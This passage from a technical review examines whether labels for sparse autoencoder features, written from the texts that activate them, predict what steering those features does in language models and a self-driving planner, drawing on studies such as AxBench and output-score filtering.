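The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a paper from this year's International Conference on Learning Representations, "Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers". A transformer with random weights has not learned to use any direction. If its features can still get scores typical of a trained model's, a good score is not evidence that a model uses a feature.

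### Weak activations, position and stance

Labels written only from the strongest contexts tend to be too narrow. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B fires most strongly on buffers, and the explainer, given only the top contexts, described something that separates or protects one thing from another. When Paulo and colleagues sampled contexts from the whole range of activations instead, the label also included cushions, "buffs" and the television series *Buffy*. The wider label scored 95% on fuzzing and the narrow one 80%. Someone with the narrow label would expect steering to produce text about buffers. The wider label suggests that the feature responds partly to the letters "buff", which makes the effect of amplifying it much harder to guess.

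Sampling widely can also make a label worse. Given the top contexts of another feature, the explainer wrote a label about food and leftovers that scored 89% on fuzzing. Given a random sample, it wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 57%.

Weaker contexts also matter for predicting what steering does, even though steering usually pushes a feature beyond its natural maximum. A feature adds the same direction to the residual stream whether it fires weakly or strongly. The later layers learned how to process that direction from all of its occurrences, and the top few dozen are a tiny share of them.

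Labels can also miss what comes after the tokens on which a feature fires. Paulo and colleagues found an "output feature" in layer 32 that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, so the tokens it fires on have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 60%. The words are easy to recognise, but to describe the feature from its contexts, the explainer would have to work out how the model predicts them.

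Fuzzing may penalise the more useful label. Suppose a feature fires on "earned a" just before "reputation". The label "reputation" would correctly predict what steering does, but a scorer judging whether the marked tokens fit that label should reject "earned a".

Third, a label can omit whether the text endorses an idea or merely mentions it. The explainer bases the label on what the snippets have in common, which may be only the topic. The label of the immigration feature that Durmus and colleagues steered, for instance, named an idea but no position on it. Even when a feature fires only on one side of an argument, a label that includes the stance scores hardly any higher than one that doesn't. Paulo and colleagues draw their non-activating snippets at random, and a random snippet will rarely be about immigration. "Immigration and jobs" therefore separates activating from non-activating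 snippets about as well as "claims that immigrants take jobs".

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that one cannot tell from random text whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest taking harder counterexamples from features with similar decoder directions. None of the studies discussed below measures how often labels leave out a stance.

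*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". The original score uses ten snippets, five of them random. If one snippet in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random snippets does is about 0.5%, so the score almost never reveals the mistake.

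Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, try to repair some of these faults with an agent that proposes competing labels and tests them on prompts written to tell them apart. On Gemma 2 models, this produced better labels than writing them in a single pass. Such an agent could compare passages that argue for an idea with passages that argue against it, which random snippets do not allow.

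Huang and colleagues also object to vague wording. More than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether all Italian food is included. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace free English with a structured language and get labels that are as accurate but more concise and consistent.

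*DECODE* (2026) discusses feature absorption, a fault that no test of one feature at a time can detect. A feature seems to track a concept but does not fire on arbitrary exceptions, where another feature fires instead. Either feature can look coherent by itself.

All these repairs would improve the description of when a feature fires, not of what it does.

### Swapping neuron values

Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neuron labels that had scored at least 0.8 in the OpenAI study and first checked them against activations. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases the label should cover and wrote sentences containing them. The team also searched a large corpus for text on which the labeled neuron fired.

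The neurons fired on 64% of the cases their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the cases where the neurons fired. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday. The labels' original scores did not help identify the more accurate labels, but all 300 scores were high, which left little room for a correlation.

The team then tested the neurons' effects by copying their values from one prompt to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, overwriting them during this prompt with their values from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The tasks included comparing years, converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs in the past tense and naming capital cities.

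For each task, the study compared three ways of selecting neurons: by the scores of labels that named the concept, at random, and by how closely activation tracked the concept in the test sentences. Neurons selected by label changed the answers about as often as random ones, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons selected by activation did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect.

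Selecting neurons by activation, like selecting them by label, uses no information about effects, yet it found neurons that had them. So in this experiment, much of the information that predicts effects was present in the activations but missing from the labels.

But the activation method had an advantage, because Huang and colleagues computed it on the test inputs themselves. They also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. Labels for SAE features could do better, since neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers turned to SAEs.

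### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues intervened on SAE features, but they wrote new labels to do so. For each feature, they took 40 prompts from contexts where it fired and cut each one off at the first token on which it fired. On ten of the prompts, they amplified the feature and listed the next tokens whose probability rose most. A language model then wrote a label from these lists.

On the other 30 prompts, the model wrote up to eight tokens with the feature amplified and up to eight without. A second model then estimated how likely the label was as a description of each text. The intervention score is the average difference:

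S = E[log p(label | steered text)] − E[log p(label | unsteered text)]

A label that fits the steered text no better than the unsteered text scores zero. If it is four times as probable after the steered text, it scores log 4, or about 1.4. Strong steering could make any feature look easy to describe by forcing the model to repeat one word. To prevent this, the team adjusted the strength for each feature until the model's next-token probabilities differed from normal by a fixed KL divergence.

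Features from the trained SAE scored higher than features from a random SAE and higher than the same features with shuffled labels. Scores were low in early layers and rose towards the output. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores correlated slightly negatively with the fuzzing scores of ordinary labels. Many features that looked uninterpretable from their contexts had effects that were easy to describe.

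Paulo and colleagues found that features with clear contexts are not, on the whole, the ones with clear effects. Arad and colleagues likewise found that high input and output scores rarely occur in the same feature. But Paulo and colleagues never gave the labels written from contexts an intervention score, so their result doesn't show that those labels mispredict effects. Their prompts also came from places where the feature was about to fire anyway, which makes its effect easier to predict than when steering on an unrelated prompt.

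### Labels written from outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on labels from contexts and compared them with labels from two methods that use only outputs.

VocabProj applies the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction and gives an explainer model the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange runs the model on 32 random prompts with and without the feature clamped to a high value, averages the change in each token's logit, and gives the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes what the later layers do with the direction. For all the MLP features of Gemma 2 2B, the team estimates that collecting contexts takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and nearly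 400 times as much as TokenChange.

Each label then went through two tests. In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five.

For the output test, the team steered the feature on three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths, which gave 12 short texts. They did the same with two other features chosen at random. They then gave a judge model the label and the three sets of texts, and asked it to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

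The main experiments tested SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and neurons from Llama's instruction-tuned version. Labels written from contexts did better on the input test and labels written from outputs did better on the output test, often by large margins. The gap on the output test was smaller in three other sets of SAE features. The table shows the percentage of labels that passed each test, with margins of error of up to about 3 points.

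| Label written from | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: input / output | GPT-2 small, residual stream: input / output | GPT-2 small, MLP: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| Raw data from all three | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
| All three labels joined together | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

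Labels written from contexts do predict some of the effects of steering. In the Llama column, the judge matched them to the right texts 49.6% of the time. If it guessed whenever a label didn't help, then labels helped for about 24% of the features. By the same calculation, they helped for 16% in GPT-2's residual stream and 1% in its MLP layers. Even the best result in the table, 55.5%, means the labels helped for only a third of the features, so labels written from outputs are also unreliable predictors.

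The test may account for part of the shortfall. Two of the four strengths were negative, so half of the texts came from suppressing the feature, when its subject is not especially likely to appear. The steering was also fairly mild, because stronger settings produced more broken text. On the other hand, telling a feature's texts from those of two random features is easy, and a vague label could pass by elimination. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves call the output test fairly noisy.

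Combining contexts and output tokens improved the labels on both the input test and the output test. In the Gemma models, the combined labels beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on each test. Giving an explainer both kinds of evidence together usually produced the best label for the input test, while joining the labels from the separate methods end to end worked best on the output test.

Surprisingly, knowing a feature's outputs helps predict when it fires. In GPT-2's residual stream, this raised the pass rate from 44.4% to 60.4%. One reason may be that many features promote the same words they respond to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include at least one word that activates the feature.

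Output descriptions also helped activate features that had no label because they had never fired on Neuronpedia's sample. Using words and sentences based on the features' outputs, the team activated 62% of those they tried in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single word after the token that marks the beginning of a text, so they may be weak evidence of where these features fire in ordinary writing.

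### Business competition and "war"

One feature that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use as an illustration fires mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, but it promotes the concept of war in the model's output. A label written from those contexts would be something like "business rivalry", and it would lead someone who amplified the feature on the prompt "I think" to expect a remark about companies or markets.

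The descriptions based on contexts and outputs fit together in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a passage about rival bidders, the feature becomes active and makes "war" a more likely next word. The contexts show when the feature is active, and the outputs show its effect. Steering on an unrelated prompt makes "war" more likely without the usual business setting, so text about war, possibly military war, is a better forecast than text about bids or tariffs.

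Another feature, from an MLP layer of Gemma 2 2B, has the context label "References to political events and milestones". Its VocabProj and TokenChange labels are both about weeks, weekends and other periods of time. The connection may be that news reports usually mention when a political event took place. If so, amplifying this feature should make the model mention periods of time more often, rather than politics.

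Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the context and VocabProj labels of 100 Gemma features by hand to see how common such differences are. They considered only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases, and the VocabProj label was a more general version of the context label in 23%. In another 23%, the labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, as with business and war. The labels had no clear relation in the remaining 13%.

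## Features that detect and features that write

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the tokens a feature makes more likely can be quite different from the texts where it fires. Arad and colleagues measure this difference with two scores for each feature. The input score measures how closely a feature follows particular tokens in the text. The output score measures how strongly amplifying the feature makes the model write particular tokens. A feature with a high input score is an input feature, and one with a high output score is an output feature. Arad and colleagues argue that because people choose features to steer by looking at the texts that activate them, they often pick input features, which steer badly.

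### Two scores from one list

Both scores start from the same list, written ℓ, of the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder direction.

For the input score, Arad and colleagues pick out the token with the highest activation in each of the feature's sentences from Neuronpedia. These tokens, repeats included, form the collection T. The score is the share of them that also appear in ℓ:

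S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

A feature that fired most strongly on a listed token in 37 of 45 sentences would score 0.822.

The input score uses only that one token from each sentence. The "reputation" feature that Paulo and colleagues found would score close to zero, although someone who read one word further in each context could spot the pattern. So a feature with a low input score can still have informative contexts.

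For the output score, the team steers the prompt "In my experience," with a factor of 10 and looks at the model's probabilities for the next token. They take whichever of the 20 listed tokens ranks highest. If r is its rank in the vocabulary V and p is its probability, then

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Without steering, none of the listed tokens is likely to follow such a neutral prompt, so the unsteered term is close to zero and one steered pass is enough. Each feature takes about six seconds on a single GPU.

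The rank hardly affects the output score in practice. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and a token with a probability of at least 1% must rank in the top 100, so the bracketed factor is at least 0.9996. The output score is therefore approximately the highest probability of any listed token immediately after "In my experience,".

This tests whether the logit lens predicts the output correctly. A feature can fail the test because amplifying it does nothing, or because amplifying it strongly affects tokens that are not in the list.

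### "Primary" and "hair"

The main example of an input feature comes from layer 8. Spellings of "primary" top its list, and it has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Arad and colleagues steered it on the prompt "She saw a". With weak steering, the model wrote about a woman in the distance dressed in black. With medium steering, it wrote about a teacher responsible for teaching her son. With strong steering, it wrote "school" over and over, with an occasional "education" and "primary school".

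Their output feature, from layer 22, has a list of forms of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. With weak steering, the model wrote about the same woman in black. At the best strength it wrote about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess, and at a high strength it repeated "hair".

Both features make the model repeat a word when steered strongly enough, but they differ in whether that word is in the list. With the "primary" feature, the model continued as if the previous word had been "primary", which is often followed by "school" in English.

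This result is a problem for confirming a label by comparing it with the logit lens. The activating tokens and the logit lens agree almost perfectly for the "primary" feature, but both give the wrong prediction of what steering does. As with the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, asking what usually comes next would have worked better, and would probably have led to "school".

The team marks the sentence about the teacher as showing no steering effect, which seems too harsh. The sentence is only one partly random sample, but mentioning a teacher would be quite a coincidence when the feature produces "school" under stronger steering. If it wasn't a coincidence, steering the "primary" feature does move the text towards a subject its contexts suggest, while keeping it fluent. The output score doesn't capture this because it depends only on the listed tokens.

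An appendix gives three more input features, with lists about engineers, machines and exposure, and their steered texts are unrelated to those topics. But these texts were generated at a steering factor of 0.2, the lowest the team tried, while the three output features beside them (activism, profiles and crime) are shown at factors from 1.6 to 6. The procedure for choosing the best strength favors factors that produce listed tokens, so it has no basis for choosing a higher factor when a feature never produces any. The examples don't show what the engineering feature does at a factor of 4.

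### Early and late layers

Arad and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Features in between tended to score low on both, and the team suggests these features play intermediate roles.

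Some of this pattern probably comes from how the scores work. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start of the network and vectors into token scores at the end. Early in the network, the stream at the word "cleared" still largely consists of the vector for "cleared". A feature that detects this vector will have a decoder direction similar to it, so the logit lens will return "cleared" whatever the model goes on to write. For example, one feature in layer 1 fires on "cleared" and "clearing", has "cleared" at the top of its list, and has an input score of 0.844. The team cites such features as evidence that the logit lens is readable in early layers. Its output is readable there, but it describes what these features detect.

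Near the top of the network, few blocks remain that could make the logit lens wrong, so output scores there are partly guaranteed to be higher. The higher scores show that the influence of late features is easier to read from their weights, not that these features have more influence on the text in general.

A feature's effect is harder to predict in late layers than in earlier ones if "context" means only the activating token, because late features promote something other than the token they fire on. It is easier to predict if "context" means the whole passage, since a late feature that promotes "hair" should fire where "hair" is a plausible next word. However, the paper does not list the sentences that activate the "hair" feature in its example.

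### "Contact" and "lenses"

In a plot of input score against output score, most features lie close to one axis or the other. A few hybrids score high on both, and one might expect them to be ideal for steering because they fire on a word and also write it. Arad and colleagues found that they don't. These are their five examples from Gemma 2 2B:

| Layer | Main word in the list | Word the steered model kept writing | Input score | Output score |
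|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | have | been | 0.911 | 0.126 |
| 13 | enter | into | 0.778 | 0.387 |
| 17 | long | term | 0.867 | 0.354 |
| 18 | contact | lenses | 0.867 | 0.215 |
| 20 | mission | statement | 0.867 | 0.299 |

The feature for "contact" turned a sentence about the news into one about "the lenses of the lenses of the lenses". In every row, the word on the right often follows the word on the left: "have been", "enter into", "long-term", "contact lenses", "mission statement".

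The hybrids seem to work the same way as the "primary" feature. Amplifying them makes the model continue as if it had just read the word they detect. Their output scores are higher because the follow-on word also happens to be in their list of 20 tokens, lower down. "Lenses" is on the list for "contact", while "school" is presumably not on the list for "primary". If that is right, the difference between an input feature and a hybrid depends on whether the follow-on word from a common phrase made the top 20, and we can infer little from it about what either one does.

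The team tested the idea with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

They computed it for the top word in each feature's list and the words the steered model generated. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 had clearly higher values than the rest, whatever their output score. Features with a high output score and a low input score had negative values on average. These features mostly make the model write the top word itself, and a word seldom follows itself in ordinary text. The comparison uses only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, those with ready-made statistics, but it supports the view that features tied to a word in the input tend to make the model produce the words that usually follow it.

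Arad and colleagues say that activating texts are a poor guide for choosing features that steer well, but the texts could still be useful for predicting what a feature does when steered. Someone might forecast an input feature's effect by looking at what follows the word it detects, though none of these studies measured how often such forecasts would be right.

### What the output score predicts

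Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score identifies features that steer well by steering each feature on 50 neutral openings, such as "Research suggests that", and letting the model write up to 20 tokens. They measured success as the average number of tokens from ℓ per text. For each feature, they chose the steering strength with the highest ratio of success to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They excluded strengths that produced more than three tokens from ℓ per text, because those texts tended to be incoherent.

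Before filtering, features averaged 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens per text. Removing those with an output score below 0.01, about 60% of the total, raised the average by around 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random subsets of the same sizes showed no such gain.

But the success measure counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score. Features that make a listed token likely after the neutral opening "In my experience," also make listed tokens frequent after fifty neutral openings, which include that same one. This result is useful because it shows that a quick measurement on one prompt predicts results on similar prompts and somewhat longer texts. It can't show that the steered text is about what a user wanted, or that features with low scores have no useful effects. For example, an excellent paragraph about teachers would score zero for the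 "primary" feature.

Choosing features by layer alone would have achieved part of the gain. Features in the later layers averaged about 0.8 listed tokens before any filtering by score, and filtering by output score raised that average to the same 1.1 to 1.4.

The output score is one of several proposed ways to judge a feature before using it, and *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) applies the idea to side effects. The output score needed a test that measured success by something other than the logit-lens list.

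### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model's answers include a given concept. It took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels, which a language model wrote from the contexts where each feature fires, so each concept came with the feature it described. Amplifying that feature and checking whether the concept appears in the answers is close to a direct test of whether a feature's contexts predict its effects.

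The steered model, an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, answers ordinary requests. A judge model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

It lies between 0 and 2, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero.

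Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring. When they amplified a dinosaur feature and asked for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, the model proposed "Dino Academy" and "Jurassic Jigs". The judge gave this 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a China feature amplified, the model responded to a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The guide got full marks for the concept but zero overall because it did not answer the question.

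A prediction that the second feature would make the model write about China would have been correct. AxBench's overall score measures whether steering is useful, so a feature can score zero even when its label perfectly predicts its effect.

SAE features did badly on it, scoring 0.191 in layer 20 and 0.140 in layer 31. Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 1.07 in both cases. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights on examples of the concept, scored 0.602 and 0.580. Wu and colleagues blame the low SAE scores partly on the quality of the labels.

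They also tried a variant called SAE-A, which used texts marked as containing or lacking the concept and selected the feature whose activation best told them apart. The selected features were better detectors, but their steering scores, 0.186 and 0.143, were practically the same as before. Knowing more accurately where features fire did not improve steering in this experiment. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute against predicting effects from contexts, though the overall score also penalizes features that do just what their label says.

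### The filtered results

Arad and colleagues blamed the choice of features. They steered the same model with the same 1,000 concept-feature pairs, then averaged only over features whose output score passed a threshold. The table lists their results below those from AxBench. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 use examples to learn an intervention on the model's internal vectors, and DiffMean adds the difference between the average vectors for texts with and without the concept.

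| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported by Wu and colleagues** | | |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| **Reported by Arad and colleagues** | | |
| SAE, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
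| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

According to the abstract, filtering out features with low output scores improves results two- to threefold. That figure comes from comparing the filtered scores, 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31, with AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140, which gives factors of 2.9 and 3.4. But the paper's own runs without a filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. In layer 31, most of the improvement over AxBench was already present without filtering.

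The team acknowledges the higher starting point and suggests that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain it. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and took instructions from separate collections for ordinary text, mathematics and code, whereas AxBench used a different judge and a single collection. A more generous judge would raise every SAE score in the lower half of the table but none of the baselines in the upper half, which the team copied from the earlier paper. Rerunning even one baseline, such as LoRA, with the new judge would have shown how large this effect is.

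The paper also says that the filtered features reach 90.7% of the best method's performance in layer 20. That figure is their score of 0.546 divided by LoRA's 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 in the same layer, which would lower the figure to 86.7%. It would be 70% against LoReFT and 51% against prompting. In layer 31, the paper ranks the filtered features first among methods that work on the model's representations. They beat ReFT-r1 and DiffMean, but they rank first only if LoReFT (low-rank representation finetuning), which also works on representations, is excluded.

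These percentages are also hard to compare because the filtered averages cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the baselines cover all of them. The concepts that passed may be easier for every method. And the filter doesn't help a user who wants a concept whose feature has a low output score, though that user can still use prompting or LoRA.

The remaining finding is real but smaller than the abstract suggests. Within a single set-up, with a judge that did not use the logit lens, features with higher output scores steered better in both layers. The improvement was large but uneven in layer 20 and modest in layer 31. The concept in each test was a label written from contexts, so the result also means that such labels are more useful guides to steering for some features than for others, and that one pass through the model helps identify which.

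### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen also defended SAE steering, but they improved the match between features and labels instead of selecting features by their effects. Their data were posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. They used the tags that people add to their questions, such as "baseball", as labels.

For every post they computed the fraction of tokens on which a feature was active. If the fraction exceeded a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They scored each pairing of feature and tag with a version of F1, a measure that is high only if the feature is active on most posts with the tag and on few without it:

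F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts on which the feature is active enough, FN is the number of tagged posts on which it isn't, and FP is the number of untagged posts on which it is. The weight w corrects for how common the tag is. With their settings, a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative for a tag that appears on 1% of posts. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and steered the 50 best pairs from each forum.

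On several forums, these features scored about as well as the LoRA figure from AxBench. Prompting still did better, so the claim in the paper's title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines holds for some baselines but not for prompting, the simplest one. The gap between steering and prompting nearly closed on the concept rating alone, which is the part relevant to prediction.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that performance dropped only a little when they removed the output score from the procedure. Using only activations and tags, the procedure still picked features that made the model write about the tagged subject, a result they call surprising. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so better labels can't be the whole explanation.

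One likely reason is the kind of feature this method finds. To match a tag, a feature has to be active on at least 5% of the tokens in a post, the lowest threshold tested. A feature that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball would meet this threshold, but a feature for the word "primary" rarely would, even in posts about primary schools. Contexts should predict effects best for broad topics like baseball. SAE-A also selected features by activation, but it used a feature's highest activation in each text, so firing on one telling word was enough. The papers do not test this explanation, but comparing the two selection rules on the same concepts would.

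Their result has limits. They chose the steering strength separately for each feature and tuned the selection procedure using steering results from layer 32 on seven of the forums. They did not use layer 17 or the other four forums for tuning, and the results there were mostly similar, which is reassuring. Tags are also simpler than Neuronpedia's labels, and prompting improved with them too. The pair could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs.

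The judge made some mistakes that lowered the scores. Amplifying a feature tagged "training" made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and the judge gave 0 for the concept. A "spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave that 0 too. Both effects make sense in hindsight, but someone might not have predicted them from the tags, particularly the change of language.

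### A self-driving planner

Predictions about steering are hard to score in text because a language model can write almost anything, whereas a model that drives a car has far fewer options. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a planner that takes one front camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. The planner combines these inputs into a single vector, proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and selects one. The SAE for the final block has 384 features, with at most 24 active at a time.

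The team edited camera images to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add a pedestrian, and left the other inputs unchanged. They recorded how much each feature's activation rose or fell. In a separate experiment, they amplified each feature and measured the change in braking. If a feature's effect can be predicted from what it responds to, amplifying features that become more active at a red light should make the car brake harder.

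Among the features that responded most to the edits, the direction of the response matched the direction of the braking effect in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between the size of a feature's response and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response explains about 3% of the variation in the effect. Gagvani and colleagues describe the alignment as consistently positive, but acknowledge in their limitations that some visually responsive features "do not translate cleanly into braking behavior".

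This result is weak even though the case favours prediction in almost every respect. The SAE sits after the last transformer block, so only the parts that propose and score paths can still change a feature's effect. The forecast has only two possible outcomes, more braking or less, whereas a language model's next sentence could take countless forms. The team increased activations by at most two units, each roughly the feature's natural spread, while Templeton and colleagues often clamped features to several times their maximum. They steered each feature in the 64 scenes where it was already most active, so the planner received more of something it was already using. What a driver should do at a red light is hardly in doubt, and the team concentrated on edits that call for stopping because the link between image and behaviour was strongest there.

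The team also made a comparison without edited images, which is closer to reading activation contexts. For 270 features, they correlated each feature's activation with the planner's behaviour across the unedited scenes, then checked whether amplifying the feature changed that behaviour in the direction the correlation predicted.

| Behaviour | Same direction | Correlation between association and effect |
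|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement | 59.7% | 0.686 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.434 |
| Curvature of the path | 40.3% | −0.289 |

The correlations for sideways movement and braking are much stronger than the percentages suggest. Probably the features with large effects mostly behave as expected, while many others have effects so small that their direction is close to random. For sideways movement, the correlation falls to 0.349 when computed on ranks, so a few features with strong associations and strong effects account for much of the correlation.

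Curvature changed in the opposite direction to the one the scenes suggested. Gagvani and colleagues attribute this to numerical sensitivity. That is plausible, because they divide the change in heading by the distance travelled, so a nearly stationary car can have a very high curvature without turning much. Even if they are right, someone predicting the change from the scenes would have done worse than chance.

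Some individual features were very reliable. Amplifying the best braking feature increased braking by 0.7 standard deviations, and it did so in every scene tested. But the team found this feature by steering all the active features and ranking them by effect, not by looking at the scenes where it fires.

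## One feature, different effects in different prompts

Steering the same feature can have different effects in different prompts. Steering determines only the vector added to the residual stream, and the output also depends on the rest of the stream, which comes from the prompt. People who predict a feature's effect from the contexts where it fires usually assume that it works as consistently as the planner's best braking feature. For example, "Amplifying this feature makes the model write about war" predicts the same effect for every prompt.

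### Normalisation, neurons and attention

Normalisation is the simplest reason a feature's effect varies between prompts, and it mostly changes the size of the effect. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each block and again before the unembedding. An added vector of length 10 therefore makes up a much larger share of a stream that had length 20 than of one that had length 200.

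MLP neurons can change its content. Suppose a later neuron reads two numbers in the stream, h1 and h2, and computes

ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron adds three times the result to the logit for "bridge". Steering adds 1 to h1.

In one prompt, h = (0.5, 1). The sum inside the brackets is −0.5 before steering and 0.5 after it, so the neuron switches on and the logit rises by 1.5. In another prompt, h = (0.5, −1). The sum goes from −2.5 to −1.5, so the neuron stays off and the logit does not change. The decoder direction, the strength and the starting value of h1 are the same in both prompts.

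Suppose we add a second neuron that computes ReLU(h1 − h2 − 2) and writes to the logit for "tea" in the same way. Steering leaves it off in the first prompt but turns it on in the second, where it raises the "tea" logit by 1.5. The same steering now promotes "bridge" in the first prompt and "tea" in the second. A derivative of the kind that Lee and colleagues use would not reveal this difference, because both neurons are off in both prompts before steering and a very small push has no effect.

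Attention adds a dependence on other tokens. An attention head at position i gives each earlier position j a score, the dot product of a query vector q_i and a key vector k_j, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Steering every position adds a fixed vector q′ to the queries and another fixed vector k′ to the keys, if we leave out normalisation and the encoding of positions. The new score is

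(q_i + q′)·(k_j + k′) = q_i·k_j + q′·k_j + q_i·k′ + q′·k′

The last two terms add the same amount to every score, which leaves the attention weights unchanged, so only q′·k_j changes them. Attention therefore shifts towards tokens whose keys align with q′, as *DISCO* (2025) proves for vectors added directly to the queries. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) states that such steering changes attention if and only if the shift in the scores varies between positions. Which tokens gain attention depends on the tokens in the prompt.

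This rerouting may matter less than it sounds. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered models from three families towards or away from a behaviour while freezing all attention scores at their unsteered values. This reduced performance by only 8.83%. Most of the effect went through the MLPs and the content that attention heads carry between positions. Because attention weights sum to one, a head that reads the same extra vector at every position passes it on in full, whatever its attention pattern. But the experiment covers only one behaviour, and a feature involved in looking things up in the prompt could depend much more on where the model attends.

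Research on how features affect each other faces the same dependence on the prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a network of interpretable features. Making the direct interactions between features linear also required freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. Like Lee and colleagues' formula, the result holds only for one specific input, so a map of a feature's effects on one prompt may be wrong for another.

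### Steering vectors that work backwards

The first measurements of this variation used steering vectors rather than SAE features. Like DiffMean's vectors, these are average differences between activations with and without some behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computed one for each of 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. Every question had one answer that matched the target behaviour, y₊, and one that didn't, y₋. They measured the model's preference as

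m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

They added the vector at the last token, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the resulting values of m. The slope is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

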